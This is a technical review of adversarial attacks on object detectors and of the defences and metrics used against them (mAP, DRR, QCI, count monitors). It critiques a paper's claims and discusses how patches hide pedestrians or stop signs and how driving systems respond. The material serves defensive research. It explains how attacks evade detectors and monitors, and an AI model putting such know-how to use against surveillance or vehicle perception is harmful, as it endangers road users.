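# Defences for object detectors under adversarial attack: detection-rate metrics, count monitoring, input purification, adversarial training and certification

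## How object detectors work and how attacks make them fail

An object detector is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Self-driving cars depend on detectors to find pedestrians, and surveillance systems use them to raise an alarm when a person comes into view. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the image, often too slight for a human to notice, that makes the detector fail. Defences include filters that clean the image and training methods that make the network more resistant to attack.

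A detector under attack may miss a pedestrian, report one who is not there, label a pedestrian as a kite, or draw the box in the wrong place. Kang and Baek (2026) argue in *Fluently Lying* that the five standard defences share a weakness: their developers tested them only against attacks that make detections disappear.

### From an image to a list of boxes

In a street photograph with one pedestrian, a detector scores a great many candidate boxes, nearly all of which contain nothing of interest. The detector in *SSD* (2015) places a handful of default boxes of different shapes at every location of several grids over the image. For each default box, the network predicts a correction to the position and a confidence for every class. The standard version of SSD has 8,732 boxes per image, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Aerial Multi-Label Pedestrian Detection* (2018).

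SSD is a one-stage detector, which means it produces every box and label in a single pass through the network. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify each region. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), removing the proposal step made detection fast enough for robots that must react in real time.

An attacker can target the parts of the confidence score separately. In the YOLO family of one-stage detectors, the network estimates how likely each box is to contain any object (its objectness) and how likely each class is if the box does contain one. In the original design, *You Only Look Once* (2015), objectness also reflects how well the box fits the object, and the score for a class is the product of the two estimates. If the box around the pedestrian has an objectness of 0.8 and a probability of 0.9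 for "person", its score for that class is 0.72.

The software then discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold and counts the rest as detections, so the number of detections depends on the threshold as well as on the image. Kang and Baek set the threshold at 0.25, the usual default for YOLO-type detectors. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) raised a face detector's threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 because the detector found faces too readily.

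Several boxes around the same pedestrian usually pass the threshold, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. For each class, it keeps the box with the highest score, discards every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. NMS is a normal processing step, unrelated to suppression as a failure. Most YOLO detectors still rely on it, though the model in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) outputs its final list without it.

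Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels lie on the pedestrian, one 20 pixels to the right of the other. They share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Kang and Baek run NMS with a limit of 0.65, so NMS removes the box with the lower confidence score. With a shift of 25 pixels, the IoU is 7,500 / 12,500 = 0.60, so NMS keeps both boxes and the detector reports two pedestrians.

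IoU is also used to judge whether a detection is correct. Under a common rule, the detection must have the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the box a human annotator drew. If that box is 100 × 100 pixels, a box of the same size shifted 40 pixels to one side has an IoU of 6,000 / 14,000 = 0.43 and counts as wrong, even though a person looking at the picture would see which object it belongs to.

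### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

Attacks on detectors grew out of attacks on classifiers, networks that assign one label to a whole image. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described inputs that look ordinary but that networks get wrong, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a fast way to produce them. Attacks on detectors followed in 2017. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, altered images to push the candidate regions of a Faster R-CNN towards wrong labels, and its mAP, the standard accuracy score, fell from 72.07 to 3.36. Shuffling the values of the perturbation left mAP at 71.97, so the damage came from the pattern rather than the amount of noise. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't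 (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, showed that physical signs built to fool a classifier did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, which have to find the sign themselves at many distances and angles. Two months later, Lu and colleagues fooled Faster R-CNN with a printed sign, but they needed an extreme pattern. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, hid people from a detector with a printed square of about 40 by 40 centimetres held in front of the body.

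Researchers compare attacks under a fixed perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to the image. A norm measures the size of that change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, an ℓ∞ budget of 8 lets the attacker change each of the 270,000 values in a 300-by-300 colour image by up to 8 steps. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) found changes of this size noticeable next to the original image, but not severe. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the budget on a few values or spread it over many. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 10 lets 100 values change by the full range, or all 270,000 change by about 5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

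An adversarial patch is limited in area rather than in how much each pixel can change. The attacker can set the pixels inside the patch to any value but may not alter the rest of the image.

An attacker's knowledge of the detector matters as much as how much they can change the image. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the detector, including its weights and gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and read the resulting boxes and scores, or prepare the attack on another model and hope it transfers. A grey-box attacker has part of the information.

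An adaptive attack also takes the defence into account. For example, some defences look for objects that do not normally occur together, and Nguyen and colleagues list two attacks that evade this check by using false labels that fit together. A robustness figure therefore means little unless we know whether the attacker knew about the defence.

Most of the experiments on whole-image attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes the image in small steps, each in the direction that makes the detector's output worse, and after each step it pulls the image back inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give it in this form:

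$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x^{t}$ the image after $t$ steps. The loss $L$ is high when a network with weights $\theta$ predicts the true answer $y$ poorly. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss changes with each colour value, and sgn keeps only whether each change is up or down. The step size is $\alpha$, $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ is the projection back into that set. The fast attack of Goodfellow and colleagues amounts to one such step.

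Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients. Their evidence comes from classifiers of small images and concerns only the loss that the attack reaches. A detector can produce very different lists of boxes at the same loss.

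The choice of loss also matters more for a detector than for a classifier, because a detector has several outputs that an attack can target. Zhang and Wang run PGD on the loss for the class labels or the loss for the box positions, while Kang and Baek use PGD to minimise the sum of all confidence scores. Both are called "PGD", but Kang and Baek's version is aimed at suppressing detections, since boxes with low scores fall below the threshold.

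### The forms of failure

| Form | What the detector outputs | Effect on the number of detections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppression (also hiding, vanishing, disappearance) | No box for an object that is there | Falls |
| False boxes (also fabrication) | Boxes for objects that are not there | Rises |
| Mislabelling | A box in roughly the right place with the wrong class | None |
| Displaced boxes | The right class, but a box in the wrong place or of the wrong size | None |

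To suppress a detection, an attacker only has to lower the box's score below the detector's threshold. If the objectness of the pedestrian's box drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the score drops from 0.72 to 0.18, and a threshold of 0.25 removes the box. Thys and colleagues tested this kind of attack by digitally inserting patches into photographs. The detector still found 87.14% of the people when the patch was random noise, but only 26.46% when it was designed to lower the objectness score. The baseline is 100% because they treated the detector's own output on the clean photographs as the truth. For the printed patch, they report only that it works quite well on video if the person holds it in the right position.

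If an attack removes the strongest box around a person, a duplicate that NMS would have discarded can survive in its place. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, therefore count a person as hidden only if no "person" box in the final output has an IoU of at least 0.5 with that person.

An attack meant to hide an object can instead cause the detector to mislabel it. When Thys and colleagues targeted only the class score for "person", the detector still found 77.58% of the people and tended to switch to another class. With one patch that lowered both scores, "teddy bear" scored higher than "person". Lu and colleagues had earlier tested a single photograph of a stop sign. Small changes to the whole image made the detector miss the sign, while small changes to the sign alone made the detector label it a vase.

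An attacker can also choose how the detector fails. *TOG* (2020) shows a picture of a person on a bicycle under several attacks on SSD, each with a different objective. One leaves no detections. Another produces many imprecise boxes, all with high confidence. A third, intended as camouflage, keeps the boxes of the clean image but changes some or all of the labels.

Kang and Baek emphasise that each of these attacks has an explicit objective. In their account, an untargeted attack, which specifies no particular wrong output, mainly causes suppression in conventional detectors. Zhang and Wang's experiments do not fit this account well. They attacked a standard SSD with PGD on the classification loss, without specifying the kind of error, and its mAP fell from about 72% to about 4% at a budget of only 2. In the detections they show, a horse and a person disappeared, a chair appeared where there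 was none, and a box in roughly the right place had the wrong label. At a budget of 8, a non-existent potted plant also appeared.

This probably happens because SSD treats "background" as one of its classes. An attack that makes classifications wrong will push some real objects towards background, others towards a false label, and some empty boxes away from background. Zhang and Wang give examples of the three errors but do not count them, so their result shows that all three occur but not how the total number of detections changed.

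Their attacks on the localisation loss displaced boxes, lowering the average IoU between predicted and true boxes, but also reduced classification accuracy. Attacks on the classification loss likewise reduced both. The two tasks share most of the network, so damage to one spreads to the other. At a budget of 8, the localisation attack cut mAP from 72.1 to 0.0 and the classification attack cut it to 1.5. These mAP figures don't show which mixture of failures caused each drop.

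Suppression is the most common aim in the wider literature, though fewer than half of attacks have it. Of the 23 attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tabulate, 11 aim to make objects vanish, six to cause wrong labels and four to create false boxes, while six aim for no particular outcome. Two attacks can do any of the first three and are counted under each.

### Five defences and a claim about them

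Kang and Baek list five standard defences. Detection-rate metrics measure the severity of an attack as the share of detections it removes. Count monitoring tracks the number of detections while the system runs and raises an alarm when it drops. Input purification processes the image before detection to remove the attacker's changes. Adversarial training trains the detector on attacked images generated during training. Empirical certification reports the score under the strongest attack tried at a fixed budget. A stronger attack may exist, so this is weaker than a formal certificate, which is a proven lower bound on the score under every attack within the budget.

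Kang and Baek write that all five were "developed and validated exclusively under suppression". All five rest on the assumption that the number of detections and their accuracy fall together under attack, which one can call count–accuracy coupling. Kang and Baek object that nobody had measured whether they do. Their counterexample is a detector built as a spiking neural network (one that computes with discrete pulses), which kept more than 70% of its detections while losing nearly all of its accuracy.

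The claim looks historically doubtful. Kang and Baek cite Goodfellow and colleagues for detection-rate metrics and Mądry and colleagues for adversarial training, but both papers are about classifiers. A classifier outputs one label per image and has no detections to lose, so the only failure in those experiments was a wrong label.

Whether a defence depends on suppression (attacks that make objects vanish) is a different question from which attacks its developers tested. A count monitor cannot detect a change of labels, whatever attacks it was tested on. Adversarial training could still help against wrong labels even if its published tests included only vanishing objects, because it does not rely on the number of boxes. The cases below use experiments on detectors to check the claim on both points: which failures the experiments included, and whether the defence would still work if every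 box remained and only the labels or positions were wrong.

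## Measuring an attack: accuracy lost and detections removed

Detection-rate metrics count the boxes that remain after an attack, right or wrong. Accuracy scores such as mAP check whether the boxes are correct. The two can disagree, so the choice of metric determines which failures an experiment can show.

### Precision, recall and average precision

Suppose that a test set contains four pedestrians and that the detector outputs four boxes labelled "person", three of them correct. A correct box is a true positive (TP). A box with no matching object is a false positive (FP), and an object with no matching box is a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects that the detector finds:

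$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Here precision and recall are both 3/4, and both depend on the confidence threshold. A higher threshold removes boxes, so recall stays the same or falls, while precision usually rises.

Average precision (AP) avoids this choice by using the whole list of boxes, from the highest score to the lowest:

| Rank | Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
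| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.6 | No | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4 | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each correct box raises recall by a quarter, because there are four pedestrians. AP is the average of the precision values at these steps, with a zero for the pedestrian the detector never finds: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. If the false box had the lowest score, AP would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75. Evaluation programs calculate AP slightly differently, but in all of them only the order of the boxes matters, not the size of their scores.

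mAP is the mean of AP over all classes. The label mAP@50 means that a correct box needs an IoU of at least 0.5, and mAP@50:95 is an average over IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95, which penalises loosely placed boxes. Usage varies: Nguyen and colleagues reserve "mAP" for the average over several IoU limits, while Kang and Baek mainly report mAP@50. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, describe the 0.5 as a confidence threshold, but the standard meaning is IoU. The confidence limit for mAP is usually far lower. Kang and Baek include every box with a score of at least 0.001.

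### Attack success rate, DRR and QCI

"Attack success rate" (ASR) has several definitions. Lian and colleagues use the relative loss of an accuracy score $M$, which can be mAP or recall:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=1-\frac{M_{\mathrm{attack}}}{M_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

Other researchers count the images on which the attack reached its goal. Nguyen and colleagues describe one object-hiding attack whose developers counted an image as a success only if no boxes were left.

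Detection rate reduction (DRR) is the percentage of detections that an attack removes. If $N$ is the number of boxes above the confidence threshold, then

$$\mathrm{DRR}=\left(1-\frac{N_{\mathrm{adv}}}{N_{\mathrm{clean}}}\right)\times 100$$

A fall from 200 boxes to 50 gives a DRR of 75%. Some papers instead report the drop in percentage points. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), a study of driving models that process images and text, subtracts the detection rate under attack from the clean rate. A fall from 80% to 40% is a drop of 40 percentage points but a relative reduction of 50%.

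Kang and Baek combine the two kinds of measurement in their Quality Corruption Index (QCI):

$$\mathrm{QCI}=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{mAP}_{\mathrm{adv}}}{\mathrm{mAP}_{\mathrm{clean}}}\right)\times 100-\mathrm{DRR}$$

A QCI near zero means that accuracy and the number of detections fell by about the same percentage. The index is positive if accuracy fell more and negative if the number of detections fell more.

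Kang and Baek describe both terms as running from 0 to 100, but DRR becomes negative when an attack adds boxes. For single images they replace mAP with precision, and some of the resulting values exceed +1,300. Precision cannot fall by more than 100%, so in those images the attack must have multiplied the number of boxes by at least 13.

### Count and accuracy can separate in both directions

The two terms of QCI come from different lists of boxes, because the count uses a score threshold of 0.25 and mAP uses one of 0.001. A box with a score of 0.1 therefore affects mAP but is not counted.

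Suppose a detector finds four pedestrians with four correct boxes, scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. An attack lowers the scores to 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. No box passes the threshold of 0.25, so DRR is 100%. The boxes keep their order and none are false, so AP is still 1, and QCI is 0 − 100 = −100. A car that acts on the reported detections would miss all four pedestrians, even though AP is unchanged.

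Now suppose the scores stay the same but every box moves off its pedestrian. The detector still reports four people, so DRR is 0. None of the boxes is correct, so AP falls to 0 and QCI is +100.

The table shows four other changes to the same starting list. It gives the numbers of missed people and false boxes at the 0.25 threshold, and the loss of AP for the class "person".

| Effect of the attack | Missed people | False boxes | DRR | Loss of AP | QCI |
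| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four boxes vanish from the list | 4 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| All scores fall below 0.25 in the same order | 4 | 0 | 100% | 0% | −100 |
| All four boxes move off their pedestrians | 4 | 4 | 0% | 100% | +100 |
| All four boxes get the wrong label | 4 | 4 | 0% | 100% | +100 |
| Four false boxes appear, with lower scores than the correct ones | 0 | 4 | −100% | 0% | +100 |
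| Two boxes vanish and two false boxes appear, with lower scores than the remaining correct ones | 2 | 2 | 0% | 50% | +50 |

An attack can push the confidence of every correct box below 0.25 without changing AP, so Kang and Baek's claim that suppression "guarantees coupling by definition" is wrong. Suppression guarantees coupling only if it also removes the boxes from the much longer list that AP uses.

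Detection count and accuracy will often fall together. If an attack lowers a correct box's score far enough, the box ranks among the many low-scoring boxes that contain no object, which lowers AP. Whether this happens depends on the detector and the attack, so it has to be measured. Kang and Baek classify one of their results, with a QCI of −16.3, as standard suppression.

QCI is therefore a useful check on coupling, but it does not show how the detector failed. A value of +100 can mean that the boxes moved, that the labels changed, or that the detector found every pedestrian but also reported four people who were not there.

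### How far the threshold changes the result

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much attack success depends on the confidence threshold. They tested three conventional detectors, three open-vocabulary detectors (which look for whatever object a text prompt names) and five small vision-language models that write out box coordinates. They trained a separate adversarial patch for each model, with full access to its weights. The training set had 1,324 photographs and the main test set 331, each showing exactly one person.

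They pasted the patch digitally onto the middle of the person, with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. A patch of that size can hide someone simply by covering them. Liang and colleagues therefore first tested a plain grey patch and kept only the images in which the model still found the person. Their conditional attack success rate (cASR) is the share of these images in which the adversarial patch makes the model fail:

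$$\mathrm{cASR}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G} f_i$$

$G$ is the set of images that passed the test with the grey patch. The value $f_i$ is 1 if no reported box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the person in image $i$, and 0 otherwise.

For all three conventional detectors, a stricter confidence threshold made the attack look stronger:

| Confidence threshold | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
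| 0.1 | 67.2% | 40.7% | 34.7% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 56.7% | 49.8% |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 65.3% | 61.9% |
| 0.7 | 83.8% | 67.9% | 68.6% |

This is probably because many of the "hidden" people still have a good box with a reduced score, as in the example with a QCI of −100. A lower threshold brings these boxes back.

The threshold can change which detector appears more robust. At 0.1, the attack succeeded on 4.5% of images for the open-vocabulary detector GDINO-Tiny and 11.1% for YOLO-World. At 0.4, it succeeded on 81.2% and 23.1%, respectively. A study that reported only one of these thresholds would miss the reversal.

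These numbers do not show that a threshold of 0.1 is safer. A detector passes the test if any of its "person" boxes fits the person, and extra false boxes do not count against it. A low threshold admits more correct boxes and more false ones, so a fair comparison would also need precision or a count of the false boxes.

The IoU limit also affects measured attack success, mainly for models that always produce a box. When Liang and colleagues raised the limit from 0.5 to 0.9, attack success on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 20.1% to 95.6%. The model still returned a box every time, but many of the boxes that met the 0.5 limit fell short of 0.9.

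### Which failures each metric registers

Nguyen and colleagues match error rates to kinds of attack. Suppressing detections raises the false negative rate, the share of real objects that the detector misses. Creating false boxes raises the false positive rate, and mislabelling raises both. A rise in only one rate therefore shows whether the attack is suppressing detections or creating false boxes.

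If both increase, the cause could be wrong labels, displaced boxes, or a mixture of suppression and false boxes. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to match boxes to objects a second time, ignoring class, because a box with the wrong label will still overlap its object.

The false positive rate is also awkward to compute for a detector because its denominator, unlike that of precision, includes true negatives. Nguyen and colleagues define these as objects that are neither in the image nor in the output, and their number has no natural limit.

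mAP adds the failures together. Missed objects, wrong labels and displaced boxes all lower it, and so do false boxes that score higher than correct ones. It shows that an attack did damage without showing what kind.

Nguyen and colleagues describe two metrics that use only counts, for attacks that make objects vanish: the share of images with at least one detection above a threshold, and the average number of detections per image. Neither changes if every box stays but every label is wrong, so Kang and Baek's criticism applies fully to both, as it does to DRR.

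It is less clear that such metrics are the norm. Kang and Baek call DRR "the standard proxy for attack severity", but none of the four earlier evaluations that Nguyen and colleagues compare lists the number of detections removed among its metrics. Three used mAP, and the fourth used attack success and the false negative rate.

PADetBench, the largest benchmark of physical attacks, uses recall. Lian and colleagues built it in the driving simulator CARLA so that they could test every attack under the same weather, light, distance and camera angle. It covers 48 detectors and 23 attacks on vehicles, people and traffic signs, with 7,200 simulated images per attack. Clean and randomly patterned objects serve as controls.

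Lian and colleagues found that attacks on vehicles cut average recall by up to 50%, while attacks on people cut it by less than 20%. They suggest that the vehicle attacks work better because their designers optimised them for three-dimensional objects, whereas most attacks on people use flat patches. Detectors also differed widely, and the most accurate were not always the most robust.

They justify using recall by arguing that an attack aims to cause wrong predictions and that the error rate equals 1 − recall. That equality holds only if an error means failing to detect a real object correctly. A car labelled as a boat counts as a miss, just like a car with no box, but detecting a car that does not exist has no effect on recall. They also report mAP, which does fall when false boxes rank above correct ones.

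Liang and colleagues come closer to a full breakdown. They call a failure an omission if the model returns no box, a substitution if it puts a box on the patch, and a displacement if the box lies anywhere else away from the person. All their patches aimed at suppression, but the results differed by model:

| Model and test images | Total failures | Omission | Substitution | Displacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
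| YOLO11s, main test set | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| YOLO26s, main test set | 65.3% | 62.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| GDINO-Tiny, main test set | 63.6% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| GDINO-Tiny, street scenes | 62.1% | 8.8% | 16.6% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, main test set | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |

The street scenes are 999 images from the Waymo driving dataset, which was not used to train the patches. GDINO-Tiny failed about as often on these images as before, but in most failures it now reported a person somewhere else. None of these models is a spiking network, so an attack aimed at suppression can produce other failures in ordinary networks too. This counts against Kang and Baek's view that such failures in ordinary networks require an attack with a more complex objective.

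The categories have limits. The evaluation uses only boxes labelled "person", so if the detector labels a person as a dog, that would count as an omission. If the patch hides the person and the detector also reports a false person elsewhere, the image counts as displacement, even though no box has moved.

### From missed detections to what a car does

A detector in a car is one part of a chain. A tracker links detections from frame to frame, a planner chooses a route and speed, and a controller steers and brakes. *AD²* (2026) distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop tests of this chain. Open-loop tests use recorded drives, so the system's decisions don't affect the images that follow. In a closed-loop test, each decision changes the car's position and therefore the next image.

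Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, ran closed-loop tests of attacks that hide stop signs. They filmed printed signs at distances from 4 to 45 metres and measured how often each detector found them. They then randomly deleted stop-sign detections in a simulator to match the measured rates. The most effective attack had a detector-level success rate of 71.2%, but none of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

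The 71.2% figure is misleading because it averages the miss rate over nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest the detector, YOLOv2, never found the clean sign either. The clean sign's average miss rate was about 66%, so the attack added only about five percentage points. The grey-patch control in Liang and colleagues' study prevents this kind of error.

Wang and colleagues attribute the absence of violations to the tracker, which keeps a sign in memory until the detector has missed it for several frames in a row, six with the settings of Baidu's Apollo driving software. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. At distances of 15 to 20 metres, YOLOv3 still found one of the attacked signs in 90.4% of frames. If misses are independent, the chance of six in a row is less than one in a million.

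Real misses may not be independent, though. A bad viewing angle or a reflection can last for many frames and cause a run of misses, while deleting detections at random scatters them, so the simulation may understate the danger.

The result also depends on the car and the object. One of the attacks caused violations in 20% of runs under Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% under those of Autoware, another driving system, when the car braked gently at 35 miles per hour. It caused none under either when the car braked hard. Printed T-shirts designed to hide pedestrians led to collisions in about 47% of runs on average. Wang and colleagues redesigned stop-sign attacks with the whole car in mind, which raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points.

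The same group then tested hiding attacks on real vehicles in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), using 30 combinations of attack, sign and car across four commercial models. Two combinations worked in all three runs, and both involved stop signs and the same car. The other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

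In three of the four cars they found a memory for signs. After showing a sign for one second and hiding it for a full minute, they drove past the spot, and the car still registered it. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must succeed throughout the approach, while a false sign has to fool the detector only once. If $f_j$ is the success rate on stretch $j$ of the road, the chances over $m$ stretches are

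$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j,\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

SysHA is the success rate for hiding a sign, and SysAA is the success rate for making a false one appear. If an approach has five stretches and the attack has a 50% success rate on each, hiding works in 3.1% of approaches and a false sign works in 96.9%. For two attacks from the same earlier paper, the formulas give 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for false signs when the attacker knows the detector, and 12.4% and 64.2% on other detectors.

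These formulas treat the stretches as independent. If an attack tends to work in every stretch or in none, hiding a sign is easier than the formulas imply, and making a false one appear is harder. Memory also cannot explain the whole result on real cars, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car that the attacks fooled has it.

Still, a car with such a memory filters out suppression better than it filters out false boxes. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a later test that fits this pattern, in which manipulated signs made commercial cars display a false speed limit or "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs.

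Several studies from 2026 score the detector and the car separately. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tests pedestrians with patches meant to make a driving model report a stop sign. It compares how many stop signs and pedestrians the model reports, but counts the attack as successful only if the car stops completely. *RACF* (2026) tests a defence against patches on stop signs, and requires the car both to brake and to stop within a set distance. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* records the longest run of consecutive frames in which the attack works, because a tracker can bridge short gaps.

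Success rates can be misleading even for systems that plan a route directly from camera images. In one test in *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch with a random texture had a 100% success rate against one planner, but the collision rates of all four planners stayed the same.

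## Monitoring the number of detections while the system runs

DRR compares the detections on an attacked image with those on the clean version, but a car on the road does not have the clean version. A count monitor instead uses a record of normal operation and raises an alarm when the detector reports far fewer objects than usual.

### How a count alarm works

1. Before deployment, engineers record the number of detections per frame in normal operation and calculate its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
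2. While the system runs, the monitor averages the count over a window of the last $w$ frames.
3. It compares this average with a limit, set $k$ standard errors below the mean.
4. If the average falls below the limit, the monitor raises an alarm.
5. The alarm triggers a fallback.

If $N_t$ is the number of detections in frame $t$ and the frames are independent, the alarm condition is

$$\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}N_{t-i}<\mu-k\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{w}}$$

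The fallback, which is what the system does when the monitor raises an alarm, is often the hardest part to design. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe three common options, which are switching to a simpler controller that does not need the faulty component, handing over to a human driver, and emergency braking. Simple controllers that work without a neural network are hard to build for complex scenes. A human may react too slowly, and sudden braking on a motorway is dangerous, so a false alarm can create a hazard.

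Suppose a detector reports 12 objects per frame on average and the count follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. The standard deviation is then √12 ≈ 3.46. With $k$ = 3 and a window of one frame, the limit is 12 − 3 × 3.46 ≈ 1.6, so the alarm sounds only if the detector reports fewer than two objects. Losing one pedestrian from a typical frame does not trigger it.

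Averaging over 100 independent frames reduces the standard error to 0.35 and raises the limit to 10.96. A steady loss of one object per frame, which lowers the average to 11, is about the smallest loss the monitor can detect. The table shows how often each version would raise an alarm if the remaining detections also followed a Poisson distribution.

| Detections lost | Average count | Alarm on one frame | Alarm on 100 independent frames |
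| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (false alarm) | 12 | 0.008% | about 0.1% |
| One per frame | 11 | 0.02% | 46% |
| Half | 6 | 1.7% | almost 100% |
| Three quarters | 3 | 20% | almost 100% |
| All | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The single-frame monitor misses most attacks that remove three quarters of the detections. At 30 frames per second, its small per-frame false alarm rate produces about one false alarm every seven minutes.

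The longer window is more sensitive but slower. If every object vanishes, the average typically drops below the limit after nine frames, or 0.3 seconds. If only one object per frame vanishes, the average doesn't drop below the limit until the window has filled with attacked frames, which takes 3.3 seconds. In that time, a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 45 metres, three times its braking distance.

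### Why video makes the alarm weaker

Video frames are not independent. A car that is visible in one frame is almost always visible in the next, so 100 consecutive frames contain much less information than 100 unrelated photographs. If the counts in neighbouring frames have a correlation of $\rho$, and the correlation fades steadily with distance in time, the window is worth roughly

$$w_{\mathrm{eff}}\approx w\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

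independent frames. With $\rho$ = 0.9, 100 frames are worth only about five. The standard error rises to 1.5, and a three-standard-error limit drops to about 7.5. An attack could then remove four of the 12 objects from every frame and escape more often than not. At 30 frames per second the real correlation is probably higher still, because most objects stay in view for several seconds.

Choosing a baseline is also difficult. A city street contains more objects than a motorway at night, so a minimum count based on city traffic would cause constant false alarms on the motorway, while one low enough for the motorway would miss most attacks in the city. Engineers could let the baseline follow recent traffic, but it would then also adapt to an attack that gradually removes detections.

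### Which failures change the count

A count monitor can reveal suppression if the attack removes a large share of the objects for long enough. It can reveal false boxes only if it also has an upper limit. In the single-frame example, the matching upper limit is 12 + 10.4 = 22.4. If an attack doubled the average count to 24, the count would exceed this limit in about 61% of frames. Kang and Baek consider only alarms for a falling count.

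Wrong labels and displaced boxes do not change the total number of detections. Separate counts for each class would show if the detector had labelled a whole crowd of pedestrians as kites, but not if it had mislabelled only one.

A suppression attack that hides only one chosen object can escape a count monitor. For example, the printed patch of Thys and colleagues is meant to hide only the person holding it. If the detector had been finding 12 people, the count would fall to 11, just as it would if someone walked behind a parked van.

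Kang and Baek write that count monitoring fails "by definition" when the number of detections stays the same, but they did not run a monitor to test this. Their reasoning holds if the count really does stay the same. However, their spiking detector lost 29% of its detections, which would lower the average in the example from 12 to 8.5. That is well below the alarm limit for 100 independent frames but above the limit for correlated ones, so whether the alarm would go off depends on the monitor's settings.

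They cite no specific count monitor, and there seems to be no published test of a plain count monitor under attack. Operators may use such monitors without describing them publicly. Ferreira and colleagues sort monitors of a network's output into four groups: adjusted confidence scores, consistency checks, comparisons between several networks, and tests of whether small changes to the input alter the result. None of these groups covers a plain count of detections.

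The closest thing to a test is a baseline in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020), a study of natural failures. The researchers tried to predict in which frames a Faster R-CNN would have a low mAP. One of their simplest predictors was the number of boxes scoring above 0.5, which they used because they suspected that detectors do worse in crowded scenes.

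Rahman and colleagues measured each predictor by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad frame above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5. The detection count scored 0.11 to 0.13 on the KITTI driving dataset and about 0.37 on BDD, another driving dataset. If they treated a high count as the warning sign, as their description suggests, bad frames tended to have fewer detections than good ones.

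A count monitor treats a low count, rather than a high one, as the warning sign, which turns an AUROC of 0.11 into 0.89. On KITTI, the reversed count would score 0.87 to 0.89, about as well as the researchers' trained alarm (0.85 to 0.90). On BDD, it would score about 0.63, compared with about 0.8 for the trained alarm. When the detector was trained on one dataset and tested on images from the other, the reversed count would score only 0.50 to 0.62.

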